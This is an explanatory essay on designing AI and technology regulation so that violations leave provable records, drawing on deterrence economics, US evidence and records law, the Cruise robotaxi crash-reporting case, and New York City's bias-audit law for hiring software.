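# Designing AI rules so that violations can be detected after the fact

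## What makes a broken rule provable afterwards

A government that wants to control a risky activity, such as developing artificial intelligence (AI), can require permission in advance, or it can let people go ahead and make sure that evidence remains if they break the rules. Permission usually takes the form of a licence, so a developer who needs one to release a model cannot lawfully release it until an official agrees. A record duty is a legal duty to create, keep, publish or hand over information. A developer under this duty alone can train, release and run a model without asking anyone. The duty matters later, when a regulator, a court or an injured person tries to find out what happened. Breaching it is itself an offence, so a company that kept no records has broken the law even if nobody can show that it did anything else wrong.

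A dealer can physically wind back a used car's odometer, but U.S. federal law requires records that can expose the fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Appeal Brief -- Required Records*, from a case that an appeals court decided in 1994, explains that every seller must give the buyer a signed statement of the mileage, the buyer must sign for it, and officials may inspect the dealer's records. If a car has 90,000 miles on one statement and 50,000 on the next, somebody has lied, and the signatures help narrow down who did.

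Several kinds of records can help prove that an AI rule was broken. Incident reports notify an authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred. Audit logs list what a system did in time order, so that someone can reconstruct it later. AI companies also hold usage records, which show who used a service and what they asked it to do. Compute records show how many operations went into training or running a model. Registers are official lists on which developers must enter themselves, their models or their systems.

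### Five links from breach to penalty

Suppose a law requires developers to tell a regulator within a week if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. If a developer discovers a theft and stays silent, five things have to happen in turn before it faces any consequences.

1. Something records the event. The company's servers log a large transfer of files to an unknown address. If nobody switched logging on, the matter ends here.
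2. The record survives intact. The retention period, meaning the time for which the company must keep the record, has to be longer than investigators need. Nobody must have altered the file either, a problem that engineers address with tamper-evident logs, in which others can detect later changes or deletions.
3. The record reaches someone outside the company, such as an inspector, an opposing lawyer or a journalist.
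4. That person recognises the breach. A large transfer might be a theft or a routine backup, and the outsider also has to know when the company found out and whether the law covers it at all. Under null compliance, where outsiders cannot tell whether silence means exemption or breach, this link fails however good the files are.
5. A sanction follows. Some authority has the power and the money to bring a case, brings it, and wins.

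Suppose the logs have a 0.9 chance of capturing the theft, a 0.9 chance of surviving, and a 0.5 chance of reaching an outsider, who then has a 0.5 chance of recognizing the breach. The chance of proof is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2025, or about 20%. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with others, provided that each is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Perfect logging and storage would raise the total only to 25%. Raising only the chance that the logs reach an outsider, from 0.5 to 0.9, would raise it to about 36%. If the chance of proof stayed at 20% and prosecutors pursued only half of the cases they could prove, the chance of a penalty would be about 10%.

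An honest company that suffers a theft may well have excellent logs and answer an inspector's letter the same day, but a company that has decided to hide something will probably do worse than average at every link, and for the same reason at each. Industry-wide averages therefore overstate the chance of catching the firms that matter most.

### How large the penalty has to be

Whether a 20% chance of proof deters anyone depends on the penalty. *Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Becker (1974), assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Suppose the offence brings an income Y, the punishment is worth f in money and the probability of conviction is p. The offender ends up with Y − f if convicted and Y otherwise, which averages Y − pf. To deter someone who cares only about the average outcome, the penalty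 times the probability of being caught and punished must exceed the gain. If that probability is 20%, a company that gains $1 million from a breach needs to face a penalty of more than $5 million.

If the maximum fine is smaller than the gain from breaking a rule, better records cannot make the violation unprofitable, because the expected fine can never exceed the maximum. Suppose that ignoring a rule saves a company $10 million and the statute caps the fine at $1 million. With a 20% chance of proof, the expected fine is $200,000. Even if flawless logs, full access and expert staff let the regulator prove every breach, the company would pay $1 million and still be $9 million ahead. To make the violation unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed $10 million if detection were certain, or $50 million if the chance of proof were 20%.

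The penalty in this calculation is everything the company loses by being caught, including separate fines for each violation, court orders, damages and lost customers. A record that supports a $1 million fine may also support a much larger private claim. A law with a low maximum fine may therefore still deter violations, but the main deterrent is then something other than the fine, and a legislature that capped the fine should be able to identify it.

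In principle, a state could also save money by catching very few offenders and punishing them very heavily. Becker showed that this is the cheapest policy if offenders care only about averages, because a lower p with a proportionally higher f deters just as much and saves on police and courts. But he also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive, so a huge fine can weaken the fifth link described above. He also reported work on seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment. That would favour better records over bigger fines, though evidence about crimes like robbery and burglary may not carry over to companies with legal departments.

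### Getting companies to report themselves

A company usually knows about its own breach long before anyone else does. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out what would make an offender report itself. If a breach has a 20% chance of being detected and the fine is $5 million, a company that stays silent will pay $1 million on average. It will therefore report the breach if the fine for doing so is just under $1 million.

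This barely changes the incentive to obey the rule, even though it looks lenient. The company expected to lose $1 million from a breach before, and it expects to lose almost that now. If there are a hundred such breaches, without self-reporting the authority proves 20 of them and collects $100 million. With self-reporting, it hears of all hundred, collects slightly under $100 million, and can assign its investigators to companies that have reported nothing. For the same reason, self-reporting cannot make up for a penalty that was too low to begin with. A company that gains $3 million from the breach will commit it, report it, pay the penalty and keep the rest.

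The result assumes that the company knows it has broken the rule, knows the chance of detection and the fine, and can pay. It also assumes that the company cares only about the average cost (a company that dislikes risk would accept a somewhat higher sanction in exchange for certainty), that reporting does the company no harm apart from the sanction, and that the company cannot change its chance of being caught.

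Those last two are the most likely to fail for AI companies. If deleting logs cuts the chance of proof to 5%, staying silent costs a company $250,000 on average and confessing costs $900,000, so the company will stay silent. The discount for reporting therefore works only if the earlier conditions are met.

The other difficulty is that disclosure may bring lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose these cost the company L whenever the facts come out. A company that reports bears L for certain, while one that stays silent has only a 20% chance of bearing L and the $5 million fine. The company will therefore report only if the sanction for reporting is at most $1 million minus 0.8 × L, which is $200,000 if L is $1 million. Once L passes $1.25 million, the company stays silent even if reporting carries no fine. This matters for incident reports because many incidents involve no breach by the company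 that suffers them. Such a company faces no fine for reporting, but the publicity alone can keep it quiet unless the penalty for silence is large or the chance of discovery is high.

### When the record is missing

A company has a motive not to keep a record that would hurt it. Legislatures can respond by punishing the failure to keep it. A 2011 bank-secrecy case in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, shows the effect. The Swiss bank UBS had given the US government bank records under an agreement to defer its prosecution, and a grand jury then demanded foreign account records from a man the court called M.H. Producing the records might incriminate him, but so might denying he had them, because failing to keep the required information was a felony. The court upheld an order holding him in contempt for refusing to hand over the records.

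A duty to keep records works only when the penalty for a missing record is comparable to the penalty for the violation it would have revealed. If a hidden breach carries a fine of $5 million and a missing log carries a fine of $100,000, a company that has broken the rule can save money by destroying the log.

Courts can also use an adverse inference, in which a judge or jury presumes that lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. This inference can be hard to obtain for electronic records in US federal civil cases. In the Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a man who had sued police officers over his arrest wanted the jury to draw it from a missing taser video. An officer testified that he had used the taser twice on the man and that each use produces a video, but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's log had only one entry for the time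 of the arrest, lasting eight seconds. The trial judge doubted that the first video had ever existed, found no proof that anyone had destroyed it on purpose, and refused to instruct the jury on the inference. The appeals court agreed, holding that the party asking for the inference must show that the other side acted with "intent to deprive" it of the evidence, and that negligence is not enough. Intent must be proved to the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not.

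This test is strict because people who lose files through carelessness lose helpful and damaging ones alike, so the loss is not evidence of what the files contained. That is reasonable, but nearly every record that an AI rule concerns is electronic, and a company can usually find a plausible innocent reason for a deleted log.

A statutory duty to keep records helps to close that gap. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), a *Judicature* article on the federal rule that the court was applying, points out that ignoring a separate legal duty to preserve records can itself suggest intent, for example when the company knew of the duty and usually complied with it. Without such a duty, a company has to preserve evidence only once litigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable, and it may have lawfully deleted everything by then. Even with one, courts decide case by case whether the duty extends to the particular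 lawsuit. If intent is not proved but the loss has harmed the other side, the judge can still order milder remedies, which the article describes, such as treating certain facts as established, barring the company from contesting a point, or letting the jury hear how the record disappeared. None of this applies if the same information is found elsewhere, which is a good reason for a law to require a second copy outside the company.

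### Records that incriminate the people who keep them

A state can make someone record evidence that is later used to prosecute them. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution provides that nobody must be a witness against himself in a criminal case, but US law does not give corporations this privilege.

The leading case on people who hold a company's files is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Randy Braswell ran his business in his own name until 1980, when he incorporated it. A grand jury later demanded the records of his two companies. Braswell conceded that the contents were not protected, but argued that by handing the records over he would be admitting that they existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It held that a person who holds corporate records does so as the corporation's agent and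 must produce them, however small the corporation is. The Ninth Circuit confirmed in *In re Twelve Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2018) that size makes no difference. Prosecutors may not, however, use the fact that he delivered the records against him personally. If Braswell had never incorporated, he could have tried to show that the delivery itself would incriminate him.

Individuals and sole traders do have the privilege, and for them the state relies on the required-records doctrine. The doctrine goes back to *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a price-control case in which the Supreme Court concluded that Congress had required the records partly to enforce the statute and had not meant to give immunity to those who produced them. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its odometer brief that an exception to the privilege would be useless if it did not cover incriminating records, since nobody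 needs an exception for harmless ones.

The Eleventh Circuit's *In re Grand Jury Proceedings* (2013) set out the conditions that later Supreme Court cases added. The purpose of the record-keeping must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind that the regulated person customarily keeps, and they must have "public aspects" that make them comparable to public documents, as when the law requires people to keep them open to inspection. The foreign account rules in that case met all three conditions. They required account holders to keep a few basic facts about each account, such as the bank's name and the highest balance, for at least five years, and to report the same facts to the Treasury each year. The court justified the doctrine on the grounds that someone who takes up a regulated activity in a sense consents to its record-keeping, and that producing a record the law already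 requires admits very little.

The Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to a tax on illegal wagers because the tax was aimed almost exclusively at people "inherently suspect" of crime. A duty on everyone who trains a large AI model looks much more like the odometer and bank rules than like the gambling tax. An individual developer might have a better argument that the doctrine doesn't cover new kinds of log, since nobody customarily keeps them. The Eleventh Circuit left open whether records must be customarily kept for the doctrine to apply, and the question does not arise for a corporation.

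### When prevention is the better choice

Once a developer has published a model's weights and others have copied them, proving the violation and imposing a fine will not bring the copies back. The threat of a fine might have deterred that developer, and imposing it can still deter others. But if the legislature misjudges how much a company gains from a violation or how likely it is to be caught, the threat may fail and leave the public with an irreversible loss. The larger and more permanent the possible harm, the stronger the case for making the developer show in advance that the act is safe.

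Prevention also has the advantage when the offender is what economists call judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (2005) showed that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause engage in the harmful activity too often and take too little care, and he expected many of his conclusions to hold for firms. For example, a start-up with $10 million might sell a product that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the start-up can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on safety. Even if perfect records proved its guilt, victims could recover at most $10 million of the $1 billion. A law can narrow the gap by requiring insurance or minimum assets, but is unlikely to require enough to cover the full $1 billion.

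The same problem arises at the fifth link when an offender is anonymous, abroad or already dissolved. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, listed the chance of escaping suit and the inability to pay among the main reasons for regulating an activity directly instead of leaving it to claims for damages. His other factors were administrative cost and who knows more about the risk. For AI, the difference in knowledge often favours acting after the fact, because a regulator that understands a new system less well than its developer may forbid harmless things and approve dangerous ones. Licensing also imposes costs on every applicant, including those who would never have caused harm.

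A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because the regulator knows too little and the threat of liability is too weak when offenders may escape suit or be unable to pay. It concluded that using both together is generally better. Record-keeping duties fit this combination because incident reports and logs can help a regulator learn what to require in advance. Licences also depend on these duties, since a licence usually comes with conditions and somebody will eventually have to prove that the holder broke one.

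## Crash reports for self-driving cars and the Cruise case

Since June 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required makers and operators of self-driving cars to report crashes. It does not generally approve the cars before they go on the road. Cruise, a robotaxi company, broke the reporting rule after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. The case took about thirteen months to go through all five links, from a recorded event to a penalty.

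### What companies have to report

The rule, Standing General Order 2021-01, applies only to companies that NHTSA names and serves with a copy. It initially covered 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). They make or operate vehicles with one of two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all of the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human has to pay attention throughout.

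The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The order covers a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Without those 30 seconds, a company could avoid reporting whenever its software handed control back to the driver just before a collision.

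The company has five calendar days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or anyone else outside a car. If the car had an automated driving system, the same deadline applies when a vehicle was towed away. The company reports less serious crashes of automated cars monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. The order doesn't cover low-damage crashes in which another road user hits the car, or near misses, because a near miss involves no physical impact.

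The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice", which means any information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. A company therefore cannot delay a report until it finishes its own inquiry. If it later learns something materially new about a serious crash, it must file an updated report by the 15th of the following month. It cannot edit a filed report. Each update becomes a new version, so the first account normally stays on file.

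The penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report is up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

These terms are looser than the ones Cruise faced. In 2023 a company had one day to report a serious crash and had to file again on the tenth day. A tow-away was enough to require a report for Level 2 cars too, and any property damage was enough for automated driving systems. The law firm Sidley noted in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order. The administration instead eased the obligations and kept the basic structure.

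### The crash and the reports

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in central San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Much of what is known about the next day comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its owner General Motors (GM) hired to investigate. Cruise filed the report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but no government officials.

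They found that Cruise had the evidence within hours. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path. An engineering director worked out from the car's data that it had moved again, and posted this in the company's emergency chat channel at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees attended a 6 a.m. meeting where colleagues discussed the movement. At 6:28 a.m. someone posted a link to the full video in the same channel. The 45-second video, from nine cameras, showed the car stopping and then setting off again with the woman underneath.

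Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. They decided to play the full video to officials and let it "speak for itself". When staff met NHTSA by video call that morning, the connection kept failing and the officials did not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video at 1:40 p.m.

Less than an hour later, Cruise filed its one-day report. The report was supposed to include "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's description ended before the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it later said he hadn't known about the dragging. He had sent the draft for approval to a communications director and two company lawyers, and both lawyers already knew that the car had moved again. Among other changes, the reviewers replaced "launching the pedestrian"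 with "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

The ten-day report repeated the same account and said there were "no updates". The paralegal had asked colleagues whether anything was new, misunderstood a reply about the woman's medical condition, and filed the report without any lawyer reading it. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November, after GM pressed for a fuller report.

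### How the authorities found out

NHTSA found the dragging by watching the video that Cruise had sent. An NHTSA official told Cruise this on 13 October, according to Cruise employees who were in the meeting.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met separately with Cruise on 3 October. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage Cruise played ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned of the car's further movement only from another government agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. Most of the Cruise employees present insisted that they had played the whole video, though with glitches, and an examination of the presenter's computer could not settle the matter. Either way, nobody from Cruise told the department that the car had dragged the pedestrian. One employee recalled hearing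 that a colleague had said "we dodged a bullet" after the meeting.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, was the last to get the footage. A Cruise employee phoned one of its analysts on 3 October and described only the first stop. The commission asked for video two days later, and on 11 October the DMV told the commission that the DMV was also trying to get a longer recording. Cruise handed over the full video on 19 October. These dates come from the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions.

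At 3:30 p.m. on 3 October, Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transit agencies over a connection that worked. A fire official asked almost at once whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and the officials had the video replayed several times. By 5 October a city politician had told a *Forbes* reporter about the dragging, and the magazine published the story the next day. Until then, Cruise had let reporters believe that the car stopped immediately.

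Cruise was therefore relying on several agencies interested in the same crash not to share what they knew with each other. It had also given or shown some of them the footage that contradicted its report. If it had withheld the video, the truth would probably still have come out, but more slowly. Firefighters had lifted the car off the woman, there was blood on the road some distance behind it, and bystanders had filmed where it came to rest. One Cruise engineer warned colleagues that anyone who compared the bystanders' footage with an earlier view from the car could work out that it had moved.

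Few reportable crashes leave this much evidence. When Cruise later reviewed its old reports, it found four more that needed extra detail about what its software had done, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA's account of the settlement does not indicate that anyone outside the company had noticed. A data breach may leave even less evidence outside the company, because passers-by cannot see or film a file being copied.

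### The sanctions

Four authorities penalised Cruise. NHTSA settled its case through its *Consent Order* of September 2024. Federal prosecutors used a deferred prosecution agreement, which the U.S. Department of Justice described two months later in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge but do not pursue it as long as the company keeps to the terms.

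| Authority | Sanction | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Immediate suspension of driverless permits | State regulations on unsafe vehicles and on misrepresenting safety information (title 13, section 228.20(b)(6) and (b)(3)) |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 | Public Utilities Code, section 5378(b): $7,500 a day for 15 days |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | Breach of the standing order (49 U.S.C. 30166 and 30165(a)(3)) |
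| U.S. Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement | Charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation |

The fines total $2,112,500. Cruise first offered the state commission $75,000, and a commission judge asked why it should not pay $112,500. The $112,500 was the maximum under section 5378(b). Claims Journal (2024) reported it as the most the commission could impose, but the commission's 2023 ruling had also cited a section that allows up to $100,000 per offence.

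NHTSA did not explain how it reached $1.5 million. If each uncorrected report counted as a separate violation for every day until 3 November, the first would account for 31 days and the second for 23. At the 2025 maximum rate, those 54 days come to about $1.5 million. The match may be a coincidence, but if it is not, NHTSA charged close to the maximum for those two reports.

The suspension probably hurt Cruise more than any of the fines. Cruise had been asking the DMV to let it expand in San Francisco, and instead it had to take its driverless cars off California's roads. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* set no end date and left Cruise only its permit for testing with a human safety driver. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere else. Resignations and dismissals followed, and Cruise settled with the injured woman for at least $8 million, according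 to Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). The settlement was nearly four times the fines, but it was for her injuries. It is hard to say how much the concealment alone hurt Cruise, since the DMV gave both the dragging and Cruise's silence about it as reasons for the suspension.

### Why the false report was easier to prove than unsafe design

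NHTSA could show that the report was incomplete by comparing Cruise's written description with the video and the form's instructions. It did not need a theory of how a self-driving car should behave. It also did not have to prove a motive, because the order penalises any failure to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully". The state commission similarly took the view that a company can break its rule against misleading the commission by leaving out essential facts, even without meaning to deceive.

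The criminal charge did require intent, and the evidence of intent was more contested. Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise nevertheless admitted the charge ten months later. The internal messages must have made a denial difficult, since they showed who knew about the dragging and when.

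It would have been much harder to prove that the car's design was unsafe. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, and Cruise's chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event. The company said it was the first pedestrian injury involving its cars in more than five million miles. A regulator would have had to show that the software created an unreasonable risk. That depends on how often such a situation arises and what a better system would have done.

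NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 16 October 2023, and it took fifteen months. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the agency's staff analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Only five were collisions, and in all five the car had taken action to avoid the person. By the time the investigation ended, Cruise had recalled the software on 950 vehicles and gone out of business, so NHTSA did not rule on whether the cars had been cautious enough around pedestrians.

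California acted on the design much faster. The DMV declared the vehicles unsafe 22 days after the crash. It could do so because Cruise needed a DMV permit to operate, whereas NHTSA had no permit to take away. The regulations let the DMV suspend the permit first and leave the company to show that it had fixed the problem.

### Tesla's late reports

An accurate report can also arrive too late to be of much use. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, its standard process for checking compliance, into Tesla. The agency had found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla filed them. Most of these crashes had to be reported within one or five days. Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch. It attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to determine the extent of the delays, whether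 any reports were still missing, and whether the late ones were complete. When it opened the audit, it had not found a violation or proposed a penalty.

The reporting deadline runs from the day the company had notice of a crash, so the gap between a crash and its report does not prove a breach. If the data never left the car and nobody complained, Tesla may have had no notice. If the data reached Tesla's servers but a software fault kept anyone from seeing it, the order's definition of notice appears to cover that case, since it includes vehicle reports that a company receives in any form. At the 2025 rate, one report filed 100 days late exposes a company to a penalty of almost $2.8 million, and 50 such reports would reach the cap. Companies remain liable for delays before the 2025 amendment, because NHTSA kept the right to enforce earlier versions of the order.

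A late report can be detected once the company files it, but a missing one is harder to find. Under the current order, a company with no reportable crash in a given month files nothing, which is a case of null compliance. This is tolerable only to the extent that police records, injured people or journalists would reveal an unreported crash.

### What the crash data can and cannot show

NHTSA publishes the reports, but the number of crashes is a poor basis for ranking companies. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so the data contain no crash rates. Companies also differ in how they learn of crashes. Some manufacturers receive data automatically from their cars after an impact, while others may hear of a crash only if a customer complains or sues.

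Suppose company A's cars drive 100 million miles and have 50 reportable crashes, and the company learns of 90% of them through its data links. Company B's cars drive 20 million miles and have 20 such crashes, but the company learns of only a quarter of them. A will report 45 crashes and B will report 5, so A will look nine times as dangerous, although B's cars crash twice as often per mile. Adjusting for mileage would not correct this, because B would still appear to have the lower crash rate.

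NHTSA warns that some of its charts can show more crashes than took place, partly because several companies may report the same crash with different details. The 2025 order should reduce this duplication by letting one company report for all those involved unless another has materially different information. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold, as business secrets, the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and parts of the written description. An outsider would most want these three items when judging whether the software was at fault. The reports do not assign blame, so the data include a robotaxi that another driver hit from behind at a red light as well as one that crashed after running it.

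The data are good evidence that a particular crash happened and of what the company wrote about it, and they can prompt an investigation. NHTSA opened its Cruise inquiry after two crash reports and two public accounts of cars getting too close to people in crosswalks. The data can also be used to compare a robotaxi operator's record over time, or with another operator's, if reliable mileage is available from elsewhere and the comparison is limited to serious crashes under the same version of the order. An operator that runs its own fleet probably knows about nearly all of its serious crashes. The data don't support ranking driver-assistance systems across manufacturers or comparing those systems with robotaxis. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers also requires care, because people often don't report minor scrapes that a robotaxi company has to report.

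NHTSA could fill the largest gap by asking for mileage, as it did in its settlement with Cruise. The company had to report every 90 days how many miles its vehicles had driven in each postal code.

### Should companies report less?

NHTSA said the 2025 changes were meant to cut unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. This reasoning has some merit. A one-day deadline produces hurried reports, and the person who wrote Cruise's first report did not know the central fact about the crash. Five days would have given him time to find out. Reports of trivial crashes also take up time that officials could spend on serious ones.

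Narrower reporting has drawbacks, though. It leaves out some minor crashes, which may be the first sign of a fault that later injures someone. Whether a crash meets the $1,000 threshold depends on the company's own estimate of the damage. A tow operator can confirm a tow-away, but a tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. Each change in the criteria also makes earlier and later crash counts harder to compare, so a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

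Dropping minor crashes from the reporting rules seems reasonable. Dropping the compulsory ten-day report is harder to defend, because it required a company to describe the crash again after the confusion of the first day had passed. Cruise could blame its first omission on haste, but that excuse was much weaker by the tenth day, when, as prosecutors pointed out, it had still not corrected the account. Under the 2025 rules, Cruise would have owed its first report by 7 October and would have had no deadline to revisit it before 15 November.

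## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms, in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It applies to any employer that uses a certain kind of hiring software in a certain way, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. NHTSA, by contrast, names the companies that must report crashes, so there is rarely any doubt about who owes a report. Local Law 144 has been hard to enforce, partly because nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

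### What employers have to do

The law covers automated employment decision tools, which use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. A program that ranks résumés is a typical example. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment.

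An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop or distribute the tool, and must have no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website and keep it there until six months after it last uses the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it, on its website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email.

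The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. It also notes that the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement. Local Law 144 does not prohibit employers from using a tool that the audit shows to be biased, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

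### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

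Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This rule of thumb does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8.

The ratio leaves out applicants whose sex or race is unknown, though the summary must state their number. Suppose 20 more women applied without giving their sex, and the tool rejected them all. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the ratio would drop to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often push the ratios in published audits below 0.8. Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, this exclusion removed 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

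### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring program. The first gives the score 40% of the weight when choosing whom to interview and 30% each to a writing test and a recruiter's opinion, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally, so the score doesn't outweigh the other two and the law doesn't apply. Applicants can't see the weights at either company.

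Wright and colleagues tested how much an outsider could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

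The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. The researchers also included employers they already knew from a pilot study, which had found 14 employers with audits, so the 5% rate may be too high for employers in general. On the other hand, the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

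The 95% of these employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to employers that use covered tools. If only 18 employers used them, all of those had posted their audits, but if 180 did, only 10% had. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where an outsider who finds no audit cannot call it a breach without knowing whether the law applies. The term describes what the public knows about an employer, and the employer itself may know that it is breaking the law. The study lists seven possible reasons for finding no audit, some of them lawful under the city's rule and others not.

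| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a covered tool but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
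| It has posted the documents where few people will find them | Probably, because the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Asking the employers did not help much. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed them for the study. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York City. If that is true, the law changed the employer's behaviour without leaving any public trace.

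Some employers seem to keep audits private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a reason to withhold audits, because a published ratio can become evidence in a federal discrimination case. That risk can keep a company silent even when reporting carries no fine, and Local Law 144 offers no protection against it.

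Published audits can also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 116, in 44 reports, by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city kept no public collection. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. Anyone who wants to check whether an employer had a valid audit two years ago may have to rely on copies that volunteers made.

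### Enforcement that waited for complaints

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or a notice. But candidates would normally learn about the tool from the notice, so someone who never received one has little reason to complain.

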